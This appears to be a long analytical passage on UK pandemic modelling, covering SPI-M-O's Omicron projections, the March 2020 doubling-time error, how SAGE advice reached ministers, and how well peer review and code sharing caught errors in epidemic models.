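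The upper figures for infections and admissions are a little over three times the lower ones, with one admission for every 200 infections at both ends. The upper figure for deaths is ten times the lower one. If the low figures belong together, and likewise the high ones, the share of hospital patients projected to die rises from 20% at the bottom of the range to 60% at the top, which explains why the range for deaths is wider.

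Comparing both with earlier waves would have raised doubts. According to Streicher and colleagues, the share of English hospital patients who died had fallen from 43% in the first wave to 32% with the Alpha variant and 16% with Delta. Deaths divided by admissions can exceed the true hospital rate because some people die outside hospital, but that cannot plausibly explain a jump from 16% to 60% in a mostly vaccinated population. Even the bottom of the range implied that Omicron patients would die more often than Delta patients had.

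Actual admissions were about two thirds of the lowest projected figure, and the share of patients who died was half the implied 20%. Multiplying these two ratios gives about one third, which accounts for the threefold overestimate of deaths.

The advisers knew they were unsure about severity. Days after the headline range, SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19* (2021) included results from Warwick that assumed Omicron was 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% as severe as Delta. For a given number of infections, admissions vary tenfold across that range. SAGE had nevertheless advised, with "high confidence", that changes in transmissibility and immune escape would affect admissions much more than any change in severity, according to minutes published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. This rule is sound early in a wave, when faster growth multiplies infections week after week, but poor for a wave expected to infect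 a large part of the population within weeks. Faster spread then adds few infections, while admissions still rise or fall in proportion to severity.

Severity was hard to measure in mid-December. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19* (2021) of 22 December reviewed early estimates from South Africa, Scotland and England and explained that they depended on how researchers adjusted for undetected earlier infections. Someone infected in 2020 but never tested looks like a first-time patient when reinfected in 2021. If the second illness is mild because of immunity, an analyst may wrongly attribute the mildness to the variant. The distinction matters to virologists, but it mattered less for hospital planning because people in England also had plenty of immunity. A later SPI-M-O paper in the files of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry attributed the much lower death rate in care homes to both immunity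 and the variant's lower severity.

### The South African comparison

South Africa's Omicron wave came before the United Kingdom's, and by mid-December it had peaked in Gauteng, the country's most densely populated province. On 19 December Pieter Streicher, a researcher at the University of Johannesburg, posted a projection on Twitter that used no transmission model. He multiplied Gauteng's peak in daily deaths by 2.4, mainly because the province missed many deaths outside hospitals, and got a worst case of 350 deaths a day for the United Kingdom, of which England's share is 295. England's actual peak was 202, a third lower than Streicher's worst case, while the bottom of SPI-M-O's range was three times the actual peak.

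One good result does not validate the method, and Streicher was judging his own post. The factor of 2.4 was a judgement. Streicher and colleagues justify it by saying that Gauteng recorded only half its deaths, but that would call for a factor of 2. The calculation also ignored age. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new SPI-M-O consensus statement on COVID-19* (2021) objected that South African reports of milder illness were "not directly transferable", particularly because South Africans are much younger. This was a fair objection to applying the South African death rate to Britain. Britain's booster vaccinations would have lowered its death rate, however, and the two differences may largely have cancelled out.

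If a smaller share of hospital patients in Gauteng died in the Omicron wave than in earlier waves, the difference in age between South Africa and Britain matters far less, because the comparison is within South Africa. Streicher and colleagues give 9% as South Africa's overall hospital death rate, which includes poorly funded public hospitals, against the 60% implied at the top of the British range. They say that SAGE dealt with the South African evidence in one sentence, which listed the differences between the countries without estimating how much any of them mattered. SAGE could have published the simple calculation next to the models so that readers could see the gap.

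The South African Covid-19 Modelling Consortium, which advised that country's government, had changed its methods after its first forecasts proved inaccurate. During the second wave it stopped producing model-based projections and built a set of indicators to detect and track the wave. By the third it was using transmission models for the longer term and simple extensions of current trends for the short term, and it published its forecasts alongside its projections for different policies. When Omicron arrived, South Africa kept its existing restrictions. Streicher and colleagues credit the consortium's mixture of methods for the good advice, but they don't score its Omicron projections as they score SAGE's. The consortium also had the advantage of seeing Omicron's effect on hospitals in its own country before it could be seen elsewhere.

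### When can anyone score a scenario?

British modellers said that their projections were conditional. SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections* (2021) carried the notice that they "are not forecasts or predictions". That defence holds for Report 9's no-action scenario, because its conditions never occurred. Streicher and colleagues argue that the 2021 scenarios are different, because ministers lifted the restrictions in July and kept Plan B in December. Each projection therefore became a forecast once the government had chosen the policy it described.

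The modellers can reply that each scenario also assumed a severity for the virus, a level of vaccine protection and a degree of public caution, and that these assumptions did not all hold. But ministers can decide whether to keep Plan B, not how severe Omicron is. To tell them what would follow from keeping it, modellers have to cover the plausible severities and, ideally, state which are more likely. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether the Plan B range contained the outcome, and for deaths it did not.

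Streicher and colleagues overstate what these ranges show by calling them confidence intervals. A confidence interval has a probability attached, and SPI-M-O wrote in July that it was not possible to project which scenario would occur. Giving no probabilities protected the modellers from being accused of false precision, but it left ministers to assign their own to figures that differed a hundredfold.

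Voluntary caution probably explains some of the overshoot, and both Warwick and LSHTM had said in July that it could. In December it might explain why there were 2,000 admissions a day instead of 3,000. It cannot easily explain the deaths, because staying at home reduces infections but does little to change the proportion of hospital patients who die.

The remaining defence is that planners need to know about bad outcomes. SPI-M-O's *Statement on their concerns for next few months* (2021) stressed that officials would have to spot a dangerous trajectory and act within days. Natalie Dean, a biostatistician at the University of Florida, had made a similar argument about American ventilators in April 2020, telling reporters that planners should prepare for the worst case because having too few does more harm than having too many. This justifies a high upper figure but not a lower figure three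 times the actual toll of 202, because a range meant to run from good outcomes to bad ones should have included that toll.

Comparing a scenario with what happened does not test the difference between scenarios, such as the number of deaths that stricter rules would prevent. Friedman and colleagues point out that policymakers need this difference and that it is extremely hard to test. An error in severity carries over into it, though. If stricter rules had halved infections, the bottom of the SPI-M-O range would have implied 300 fewer deaths a day at the peak, when the true reduction would have been about 100.

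Modellers could have tested their models on earlier policy changes by entering data on how much people had actually moved about and comparing the results with simple extensions of the trend. Streicher and colleagues say SAGE never did this. One of the co-authors, Joel Hellewell, had worked on the LSHTM modelling team. In November 2021, shortly before Omicron, he wrote that modellers "continued to deploy their essentially unverified models again and again".

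Their own attempt at such a test shows that it is difficult. They applied a current program for estimating R to London's reported cases up to 20 March 2020 and found that R was already below 1 before lockdown. But Britain was then testing mainly hospital patients, and restricting testing can make an epidemic seem to slow even when infections are not slowing. The estimate agrees with Wood and Wit's work on deaths and hospital data, which is better evidence.

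## How results reached ministers and who checked them

The ranges that SPI-M-O published in 2021 came from a procedure in use since January 2020. University teams and Public Health England, then the government's health protection agency, brought their results to SPI-M-O, which met at least weekly and grew to about 50 modellers. The members agreed a consensus statement and sent it to SAGE, which combined it with advice from doctors, virologists and behavioural scientists. SAGE's minutes were then circulated across government. SAGE's two chairs, Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, briefed the prime minister in person.

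In *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (2021), Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues describe how SPI-M-O, to which they contributed, checked its work. Fellow members quickly reviewed the methods and data behind a result, and the group wanted at least two independent analyses of every policy question. It put less emphasis on whether others could reproduce the results. According to *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020), modellers at the 18 March 2020 meeting agreed to publish their programs but said doing so immediately would distract them from other work.

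Comparing teams is a good way to catch a slip that only one team has made, such as a bug. It works much less well when the teams share data or assumptions. Suppose n teams each estimate the same quantity with a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two teams have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average is then

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging the estimates of four independent teams halves the error, but if the teams' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the error by only 8%. Members can't easily tell whether the errors are correlated, because teams that share a mistake will agree closely with one another.

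Brooks-Pollock and colleagues say that the SPI-M-O teams' data sources often overlapped, that many members had written papers together for years, and that a shared theoretical background let them assess each other's work immediately. But according to a summary of the Inquiry's hearings by NHS Providers, which represents English health service trusts, none of the core SPI-M-O models in the early stages included care homes or hospitals. The teams had adapted influenza models, which concentrate on schools. Comparing the models with one another could not have revealed this omission because they all shared it.

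### Five to seven days, or three

The most serious shared error of March 2020 understated the danger. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), dated 2 March, gave a best estimate of four to six days for the doubling time in Wuhan. It warned that the UK figure might differ and that accurate British estimates would take weeks.

In the meantime the advisers kept using a similar figure. On 16 March SAGE noted that British cases might be doubling every five to six days (*Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 16th March 2020*, 2020), and Boris Johnson gave the public the same figure that day. Two days later SAGE still considered five to seven days reasonable. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) corrected the figure, and *SAGE 18 minutes* (2020) then did the same.

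| Date in March 2020 | Group | Doubling time | What was doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | SPI-M-O | 4 to 6 days | Infections in Wuhan |
| 16 March | SAGE | 5 to 6 days | UK cases |
| 18 March | SAGE | 5 to 7 days | UK epidemic, before new measures took effect |
| 20 March | SPI-M-O | 3 to 5 days | UK patients in intensive care |
| 23 March | SAGE | 3 to 4 days | UK patients in intensive care |

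The evidence for a shorter doubling time came mainly from a team led from the University of Manchester. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) fitted exponential growth to nine days of confirmed cases from each of several European countries, starting when the country had about 20 cases. Cases doubled every 2.2 to 4.3 days, and in just under three days on average. Because confirmed cases can mislead, the team also looked at Italian hospital and intensive-care admissions, which had doubled every two to three days. They point out that missing a constant share of infections, even nine in ten, does not affect the estimated doubling time. A rapid expansion of testing could exaggerate growth, though probably not for long or in so many countries at once.

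A doubling time of three days may still be slightly too short for Britain, since Neil Ferguson later estimated about four. Over 14 days, infections grow 4-fold if they double every seven days, 7-fold if every five, 11-fold if every four and 25-fold if every three. Someone planning two weeks ahead with a five-day doubling time would therefore have expected less than a third of the infections that a three-day doubling time produces.

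The error also distorted estimates of how many people already had the virus. According to *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020), SAGE realised on 13 March that the data reaching the modellers were five to seven days old and that Britain had more cases than it had thought. To bring six-day-old data up to date, a modeller multiplies by two if infections double every six days, but by four if they double every three. SAGE raised its estimate of the number of cases but not of how fast they were growing, concluding that the country might be further ahead on the epidemic curve but remained on "broadly the same epidemic trajectory".

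### Why the comparison missed it

Part of the explanation is that the teams were comparing R0. In early March, SPI-M-O put it at 2 to 3 in Wuhan, in line with most official estimates. But R0 doesn't measure how quickly one infection leads to the next. Pellis and colleagues cite an influential early study that derived an R0 of 2.2 from a doubling time of 7.4 days by assuming long gaps between one infection and the next, as with the related SARS virus. If the gaps are short, the same R0 fits an epidemic that doubles every 3.5 days. Two teams could therefore agree on R0 while one expected hospitals to fill twice as fast as the other.

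Another part of the explanation is that early estimates of the doubling time from Wuhan, published in prominent journals by well-known groups, dominated the discussion. Jonathan Read and colleagues, who contributed to SPI-M-O, had found faster growth in the Chinese data in January 2020, but had published it only as a preprint, a paper not yet reviewed by a journal. Groups that give most weight to the most cited figure when forming a consensus tend to overlook results like this one.

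Better evidence was also available from Italy. On 18 March SAGE recorded that the UK was following broadly the same growth rate as Italy and, two points later, that a doubling time of five to seven days was still reasonable. Those two statements are hard to reconcile, because Italian admissions had doubled every two to three days. Finding the discrepancy did not require a model, since Pellis and colleagues write that the speed of growth was clear from simple graphs of the cases.

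On 20 March they presented their results to the modelling group. Public Health England's modellers, working separately with data on English cases and deaths, also reported a doubling time of three days, and SPI-M-O changed its estimate that day. So comparing teams' results eventually caught the error, once two teams had stopped relying on data from Wuhan and looked at European data.

### What the error did to the timing

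In early March the government was planning to slow the epidemic without stopping it. SPI-M-O advised on 2 March that reducing contacts would flatten the peak but was unlikely to reduce the total number of cases much, and that cases would surge after strict measures ended. On that view, timing mattered and acting too early was a risk. A critic on the blog julesandjames (2023) recalls that the advisers also feared pushing the epidemic into the following winter. If the epidemic was growing slowly, waiting seemed to carry little risk. According to the BBC, Vallance later told the Inquiry that the scientists had been "wrong" to think that restrictions short of a lockdown could produce a manageable wave with such precision.

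A paper that Whitty sent to Johnson on 18 March shows how much the assumed doubling time mattered. According to extracts published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), London had 800 intensive-care beds and just over 100 COVID-19 patients in them. The paper projected that the beds would be full in 15 days if numbers doubled every five to six days and the measures already taken had no effect. Going from 100 patients to 800 takes three doublings, so at five days per doubling the beds would be full in 15 days, on 2 April. At three days per doubling, they would be full in nine days, on 27 March.

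Those six days mattered because SPI-M-O estimated that new measures would take two to three weeks to reduce admissions to intensive care. A measure introduced at once might just have helped in time if 15 days were left, but not if only nine were. On 20 March SPI-M-O told SAGE that London was very likely to run out of intensive-care beds by the end of the month even if the government acted that day.

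Advisers have since given an earlier date for the correction than the one in the minutes. Evidence to the Inquiry, quoted by julesandjames (2023), attributes the underestimate to poor and delayed data and implies that the advisers had recognised the faster growth by the weekend of 14 and 15 March. The blog disputes this, and the minutes of 16 and 18 March support the blog. The advisers may be treating two corrections as one, since SAGE did discover that weekend that there were more cases than expected. Some members may also have already changed their minds about the speed, which the minutes would not show because they recorded the consensus.

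On 16 March, SAGE called for more social distancing "as soon as possible" while still wrongly assuming a doubling time of five to six days. It changed its advice because it now had more cases and a firm figure for hospital capacity. The error probably contributed to the underestimate of cases before 16 March. For a few days afterwards, it probably also made it seem safer to wait and see whether the advice to stay at home was working, although reliable data on that were two to three weeks away.

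Pellis and colleagues say their analysis provided key evidence for the closure of pubs and restaurants on 20 March and for the lockdown announced on 23 March. They are judging their own influence, and they add that a lockdown was already becoming unavoidable. The new estimate could hardly have reached ministers through the formal route in time for the pub closure. According to SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on 2019 novel coronavirus (COVID-19), 20 March 2020* (2020), SAGE discussed it on 23 March, three days after the closure and long enough for the epidemic to double.

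### How much Report 9 moved the government

Imperial published Report 9 on 16 March, the day the advice changed. SAGE had already advised on 13 March that household isolation and the distancing of older people should start soon. It attributed the change on 16 March to "accumulating data", including data on critical-care capacity. The minutes do not mention the report, although many people have assumed that it caused the change.

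Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser at the time, told the Inquiry that Report 9 had almost no influence on the decision to lock down, according to a summary of his evidence by Wood and colleagues. He credited the decision to himself and four people he had consulted (a pure mathematician, a chemist and two specialists in artificial intelligence), who assumed exponential growth and urged extreme suppression. Wood and colleagues are critics of the lockdown who find this account absurd, and Cummings had reasons to emphasise his own part. On 18 March he warned Johnson that the health service in London would collapse in 15 days. Whitty's paper of the same date gives the same figure, so even someone as alarmed as Cummings was probably working from the slow doubling time.

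Neither account rules out that Imperial's work had an influence apart from its published report. Ferguson sat on SAGE and attended its meeting on 16 March. SAGE framed its objective that day as keeping critical cases within the number of intensive-care beds, and noted that modelling suggested this might be possible with sufficient interventions. The main comparison in Report 9 was also between demand for beds and capacity, and only suppression kept demand within capacity. This result seems likely to have helped change the plan, probably before the public saw it. There is little sign that the better-remembered projection of 510,000 deaths did so.

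Ministers also could not use Report 9 to predict the effects of a lockdown, because it did not simulate one. SPI-M-O had done little to model one either. One of its members, John Edmunds of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the Inquiry that the group was slow to model lockdown in detail because he was unsure that such radical measures were politically acceptable. On 20 March SPI-M-O wrote that it was too uncertain about the epidemic to model additional measures meaningfully. Ministers ordered the lockdown three days later, based on the epidemic's growth rate and the number of hospital beds.

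The American route had fewer steps, with no body to reconcile the rival models before officials saw them. The White House drew on IHME and Imperial, while states and cities chose their own models, sometimes with very different results. Officials therefore depended on whichever team they happened to pick, but this arrangement could also show them a range of estimates that a consensus would have hidden. *Disease transmission and control modelling at the science–policy interface*, a review, describes a study that estimated hospital demand in Philadelphia under several doubling times, whereas Whitty's paper on London used only one.

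### The Inquiry on who sat on SAGE

In *Core decision-making and political governance*, the Inquiry's report on these decisions, Hallett (2025) concluded that SAGE worked well and did not need fundamental change. The Government Office for Science, which runs SAGE, had argued much the same. But Hallett found that SAGE's members had come largely from existing networks. Vallance and Whitty chose the first participants, and Vallance acknowledged that picking scientists who were already known posed a "risk to diversity". Leon Danon, a modeller on SPI-M-O, told the Inquiry that teams from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had dominated the group and that this made its advice less robust.

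The doubling-time case gives Danon some support, since the correction came from a Manchester-led team and from Public Health England. Adding other disciplines would probably have helped less here, because an economist or ethicist on SAGE would have had no particular reason to doubt a growth rate, though they might have asked about costs earlier. Hallett recommended that the government keep an open register of experts and refresh it regularly.

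She also examined SAGE's practice of giving ministers a consensus view, which it adopted after a review of the 2009 influenza pandemic recommended unified advice. Mark Woolhouse, the Edinburgh epidemiologist, objected that the practice left out minority views and so steered ministers towards a narrow set of options. Whitty replied that he and Vallance described the spread of opinion when they briefed the prime minister, and that officials could watch the meetings. Jonathan Van-Tam, his deputy, argued that a prime minister faced with several expert opinions would ask which one to believe and end up with one person's view.

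Van-Tam's objection is strong against giving ministers a pile of rival papers, but weaker against a single statement that includes a range and the reason for it, such as "five to seven days from Wuhan, two to three from Italian hospitals". Hallett largely sided with the consensus but wanted future minutes to state how confident the group is and explain what causes the uncertainty. Whitty agreed that SAGE should have graded its confidence from the beginning.

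Vallance and Whitty also did not report ministers' discussions back to SAGE. This protected the scientists from political pressure but left them unsure what the government wanted or had understood. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural group, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". Ministers rarely questioned the scientists directly, and may not have been able to ask much. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his private notes that Johnson had struggled with "the whole concept of doubling times".

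### Who should have asked the questions?

The philosophers Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant hold leaders responsible in *How Government Leaders Violated Their Epistemic Duties During the SARS-CoV-2 Crisis* (2020). They argue that a government that takes away basic liberties must justify doing so with good evidence that the danger is grave and that the restrictions will work without doing unacceptable harm. In their view, leaders accepted projections built on poor early data without meeting that burden. They therefore acted wrongly whether or not lockdowns turned out to be the right policy, just as a court that convicts without proof does wrong even when the defendant is guilty.

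Philippe van Basshuysen and Lucie White (2021) replied in *Were Lockdowns Justified?* that Winsberg and his colleagues had not supported the factual claims behind this charge: that the projections were inadequate, that epidemiologists were biased, that the evidence for lockdowns was too weak and that lockdowns did more harm than good. They concluded only that the case against lockdowns had not been made, not that lockdowns were justified. Winsberg and his colleagues answered that this attacked a position they did not hold, since their argument was about who had to supply the evidence.

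The two sides are partly arguing about different questions, because a burden of proof can go unmet even if critics cannot prove the opposite. The doubling-time error is awkward for both. Nobody in government seems to have asked why a British estimate should rest on data from Wuhan, and a simple question about Italy might have exposed the mistake, which supports Winsberg and his colleagues. But the answer would have been more alarming than the advice the government received, so a duty to question only the evidence for restrictions would miss errors of this kind. Demanding better evidence before acting is also risky. Pellis and colleagues calculated that cases could grow eightfold in the nine days before a measure's effect became visible.

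How far ministers could have done the questioning themselves also matters. *Science and policy in extremis* (2021), the philosopher Jonathan Birch's study of SAGE's minutes from early 2020, concentrates on the advisers. It distinguishes advice that sets out the options and their likely consequences from advice that recommends one of them. Birch argues that scientists should normally avoid recommending an option, so that voters can hold elected politicians responsible for the choice, but that a grave emergency can justify an exception.

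By that distinction, SAGE made recommendations. Its remit limited it to scientific matters and left policy to ministers, but its summary of 16 March advised introducing additional measures as soon as possible, and that of 18 March advised closing schools. Birch mainly faults SAGE for relying too heavily on one set of "reasonable worst-case" assumptions, which officials had adopted for planning. He does not regard the recommendations as its main mistake, nor does he accuse it of too little caution. His criticism fits the doubling time well, because once a committee has agreed a number for planning, people stop treating it as an estimate that new data might overturn.

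The UK Covid-19 Inquiry put most of the blame for the late response on the governments, finding that lockdowns became inevitable only because of their "acts and omissions". Ministers chose the timing and the strategy, but the advisers bear more of the responsibility for the slow doubling time estimate. They had the data and the training to check it, and Johnson repeated in public exactly what they had told him.

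Hallett's proposal is close to Birch's rule for normal times. She wants advisers to give ministers a set of options, with the likely effects of each, and let them decide. To do that in March 2020, the modellers would have had to work out the effects of a full lockdown weeks before anyone in government had said it was possible.

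## What journal peer review can detect

SPI-M-O's members reviewed one another's results within days. Journal review is slower and uses outsiders. An editor sends a manuscript to two or three specialists, who advise whether to publish it and what to change. Some of the pandemic's faulty results reached the public without this review, and others passed it uncorrected.

| Work | Journal review before people used it | Main fault |
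|---|---|---|
| Report 9, March 2020 | None | Others quoted the death toll without its condition |
| IHME's first forecasts, March 2020 | None | A bell curve that fell too fast |
| Swedish agency's Stockholm report, April 2020 | None | An impossible ratio of infections to cases |
| Flaxman and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2020 | Yes, though a version was public by April | R could change only on set dates |
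| Knock and colleagues, July 2021 | Yes, but not for the first version of December 2020 | Few turning points, and delays shorter than the cited ones |
| Pekar and colleagues, *Science*, July 2022 | Yes | Three coding errors |
| Fisman and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | A result that followed almost directly from an assumption |

Peer review would probably have caught the Swedish error, since a journalist noticed it within a day. Jewell and colleagues made roughly the criticisms of the American forecasts that a referee would have made, but their article came out 19 days after the forecasts, when states were already using them to plan.

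Report 9 had less to gain from peer review. A referee might have asked Ferguson's team to repeat the condition behind the projected death toll next to the figure, and to give ranges instead of results from single runs. But even a one-week review would have ended on 23 March, the day the government announced the lockdown. Referees had also passed earlier papers based on this model, and its code had stayed undocumented.

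### A few hours with a manuscript

A reviewer receives the manuscript and a supplement, which for a large model may hold most of the equations and inputs. Reviewing is usually unpaid and done around a job, so it tends to take hours rather than days. A reviewer might spend an hour reading the abstract, studying the figures and judging whether the conclusion is new and follows from the results, then two hours on the methods and an hour on selected parts of the supplement, before writing the report.

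Peer reviewers seldom run a model's code. According to *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, an article about mistakes in epidemiology papers, reviewers rarely have the data or the code, and realistically would not have time to check them if they did. The article gives the example of a relative risk of 1.07 misprinted as 1.70. Someone might notice the error if it were in the paper's main result, but a typical study reports dozens of such estimates, and any of them may later be used in a policy analysis.

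Large models are harder for referees to check. Reading CovidSim's 15,000 lines of code at ten seconds a line would take about 42 hours, and no referee could have rerun the computations behind Knock's results, which took months of processor time.

Several of the faults in the reviewed papers could have been found without any of that, though. Anyone could have found Knock's two wrong delays by checking two of the references, and Wood explained them to general readers in a *Spectator* article, *Covid and the lockdown effect*. The journal printed the same values, so the referees either did not check them or accepted an explanation. A referee working by hand could also have caught the wrong definition and the missing sensitivity analysis in the 2024 paper by Fisman and colleagues, unless these faults were introduced after the review.

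Flaxman's case differs because the team stated its rule for R openly. The referees presumably saw this debatable assumption and thought it acceptable.

Only the errors in the origins paper by Pekar and colleagues were impossible to detect from the manuscript. A typing mistake in the program showed up there only as a Bayes factor of 60, which did not look wrong.

### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers have measured how much reviewers miss by adding errors to papers and counting how many the reviewers reported. In 1998 Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, added eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied found two errors on average, and 16% found none. Nobody found more than five (also reported in the review article *The Peer Review Process*). The experiment tested whether reviewers find more errors when they don't know who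 wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made any difference.

In a larger test, published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers that had already passed review. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, between 418 and 522 *BMJ* reviewers examined each paper, and the average reviewer found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* notes that all three papers reported randomised trials. Trials are probably easier to review than epidemic models, because they follow a standard design and reviewers know what to look for.

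So a reviewer finds between a quarter and a third of the serious errors on the page. Journals use more than one reviewer, which helps. If each has a probability p of finding a given error, and they work independently, the probability that all n of them miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of finding an error, two reviewers will both miss it 49% of the time, and three will all miss it 34% of the time. Real reviewers will do worse because some errors are easier to find than others, so the second reviewer tends to find the same errors as the first.

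The counts may slightly understate how many errors reviewers can detect, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has reason enough to reject a paper and little reason to keep looking. But the experiments also made detection easier in an important way, because every planted error was in the text. If a bug is in a program that no reviewer opens, each reviewer's chance of finding it is close to zero, and adding reviewers does not help.

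Reviewers also miss things because they trust the authors. In July 2020 the *BMJ* published a study of the effect of lockdown-type measures across many countries. The journal at first displayed a notice that there were no referees' reports to show, then posted them. *Sorry, there is no peer review to display for this article* (2020), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses the reports. The reviewers asked many questions about the data, such as how responses had varied within countries. They raised no serious concern about the statistical modelling, which was the paper's real weakness according to the post. One reviewer mentioned the research team's strong background, and another praised what the team had done with flawed data.

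Referees also come from the same field as the authors and may share their habits. Wood and colleagues point to a third influential model of the English epidemic, from the Medical Research Council's biostatistics unit in Cambridge. It let the contact rate change every week after lockdown but held it constant before, so its estimated infections had to surge until lockdown whatever the data showed. Three teams had built much the same assumption into their models, and a referee from any one of them would have had little reason to question it in the others' work.

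*Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* reports that training and mentoring schemes for reviewers have had little effect, although in a survey it cites, 56% of reviewers said they lacked guidance on how to review and 68% thought formal training would help. Checklists look more promising. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained beginners with a checklist tool were better than journals' usual process at spotting inadequate reporting of trials. Even a check that narrow would have found many problems in epidemic models.

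### Could anyone have run the models?

A referee who did want to test a program needed its code. In *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models*, Zavalis and Ioannidis (2022) used software to search 1,338 papers from 2019 and 2021, 818 of them about COVID-19, for phrases suggesting that code or data had been shared. The software found shared code in 21.5% of the papers and shared data in 24.8%, while 69% seemed to share neither. The researchers then read a tenth of the papers in each group and raised the estimates to 26.0% for code and 41.1% for data. Before this correction, 25% of the COVID-19 papers shared code, compared with 14% of the 2021 papers on other diseases.

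Henderson, Hickson and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility of COVID-era infectious disease models*, tried to run the code that modellers had shared. They took 100 randomly chosen papers released between January 2020 and August 2022 and the 100 most cited from the same period, with seven papers in both sets. For each paper, they set up two clean virtual computers, one with Windows and one with Linux, and followed the instructions supplied with it. They fixed small problems such as wrong file paths and set no time limit, so some runs took weeks.

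| | 100 random papers | 100 most cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| In peer-reviewed journals | 91 | 95 |
| Link to code | 19 | 48 |
| All main results reproduced | 4 | 11 |
| Some results reproduced | 8 | 22 |

The most cited papers were far more open, but an outsider could still regenerate all the main results of only one in nine. Most failures had mundane causes, such as missing scripts or a demonstration of the method shared in place of the program that made the figures. It was very rare for code to run properly and give results different from the published ones. That is mildly reassuring about the papers that shared working code, but it isn't evidence about the rest.

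Almost all of these papers had passed peer review, so review evidently does not screen out papers whose code fails to run. It does not enforce journals' own rules either. Of 34 papers in journals that required a statement about code, only 18 gave a working link, although links are easy to check. Henderson and colleagues want reviewers to confirm that the code exists and reproduces the results, but they acknowledge that very few of the papers eligible for their study would probably have passed. Other fields may be no better, since an earlier study of 55 papers in computational physics reproduced none of them.

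Reviewers can also check whether a paper describes its model well enough for someone else to rebuild it. *An implementation framework to improve the transparency and reproducibility of computational models* (Pokutnaya, Childers and colleagues, 2023) lists 22 things a modelling paper should report, from the software version to a table of input values. *Inter-rater reliability of the infectious disease modeling reproducibility checklist (IDMRC)* (Pokutnaya, Van Panhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes how four readers applied the list to 46 COVID-19 papers from March to July 2020. They judged that 70% of the papers provided their data, 25% provided their code, 39% listed all their input values in one place, and 19% explained clearly how the pieces fitted together to produce the results. The readers agreed on whether a paper contained a complete description of its model only 53% of the time,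 which suggests that a referee's judgement on this point depends partly on who the referee is.

Wood and colleagues, who are among Imperial's sharpest critics, credit its modellers with providing the data, equations and code that made replication possible. They found other models used by SPI-M impractical to replicate from what their makers had provided. Imperial's faults are well documented partly because outsiders could look for them, and a team that shared nothing may have no known errors only because outsiders could not check its work.

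### What changes between preprint and journal

There is little sign that peer review makes papers more open. Henderson and colleagues cite a survey by Collins and Alexander in which 21% to 33% of COVID-19 preprints shared their code, about the same share as Zavalis and Ioannidis found in journal papers. One of Pokutnaya's readers looked again at the five papers that scored highest on the checklist and the five that scored lowest, all of them originally preprints. Journals had since published four of the ten. Three of those four reported no more checklist items than before, and the fourth added only a reference to the software it used. Four papers is a tiny sample, but improving on the checklist should have been easy.

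The substance of a paper can improve more. Between December 2020 and July 2021, Knock and colleagues met two of their critics' objections and dropped a striking claim about care homes. They also doubled the number of "particles", the random copies of the epidemic that the program runs side by side, keeping those that best match the data. The first version used 96, which is very few for a model that tracks about 700 numbers. Referees may have asked for these changes, or the team may have made them on its own or in response to critics. The changes improved the paper but did not alter the assumption that mattered most for the 23,000 figure.

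Wood's paper on the timing of the first wave also changed before journal publication. The version publicised in Bristol Maths Research's *UK Covid-19 infection peak may have fallen before lockdown, new analysis shows* (11 May 2020) relied on Imperial's estimate of the time from symptoms to death, which came from 24 patients in Wuhan. The journal version, *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (Wood, 2021), pooled three studies with a total of 99 patients and repeated the analysis with many plausible versions of the delay. It also covered the two later lockdowns and refitted Flaxman's model. Its conclusion about the first wave was the same, but the evidence was much better.

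A referee judges whether a paper's question is sensible, its method reasonable and its conclusion in proportion to the results, but trusts that the program does what the paper says. Defenders of peer review can fairly say that nobody promised an audit. The *BMJ* reviewers did press the authors on their data, and many papers are clearer for having had a sceptical reader. Problems arise when people outside science take "peer-reviewed" to mean that somebody has checked the numbers. Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the American Medical Association's journal, once remarked that peer review would never get onto the market if it were a drug. That is a fair comment on the planted errors, but it assumes that peer review was meant to catch them.

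### The critics' wait

Wood makes the opposite complaint, that review kept good criticism out. In slides from 2025, under the heading "Self-censoring science", Wood and colleagues wrote that referees withheld peer-reviewed status from his paper until March 2021 without questioning its results. He told Skuse, in *Assumptions, data, models and Covid-19*, that editors repeatedly rejected papers that contradicted the accepted account of the epidemic, or that review took a very long time. He thought the people responsible believed they were doing the right thing.

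The dates partly support his account. Wood (2020) posted the first version on 5 May 2020. *Biometrics* received the paper 228 days later, on 19 December, and accepted it on 17 March 2021. That review took 88 days, which is not slow for a statistics journal. Rejections by other journals would explain the first gap, but revising and extending the paper would also explain some of it. Wood does not name the journals or quote the referees, and no editor or referee seems to have publicly given their side.

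Referees could also ask legitimate questions, such as whether smoothing had made infections seem to peak too early. The journal version examines that problem at length, so either a referee questioned the results or Wood expected one to.

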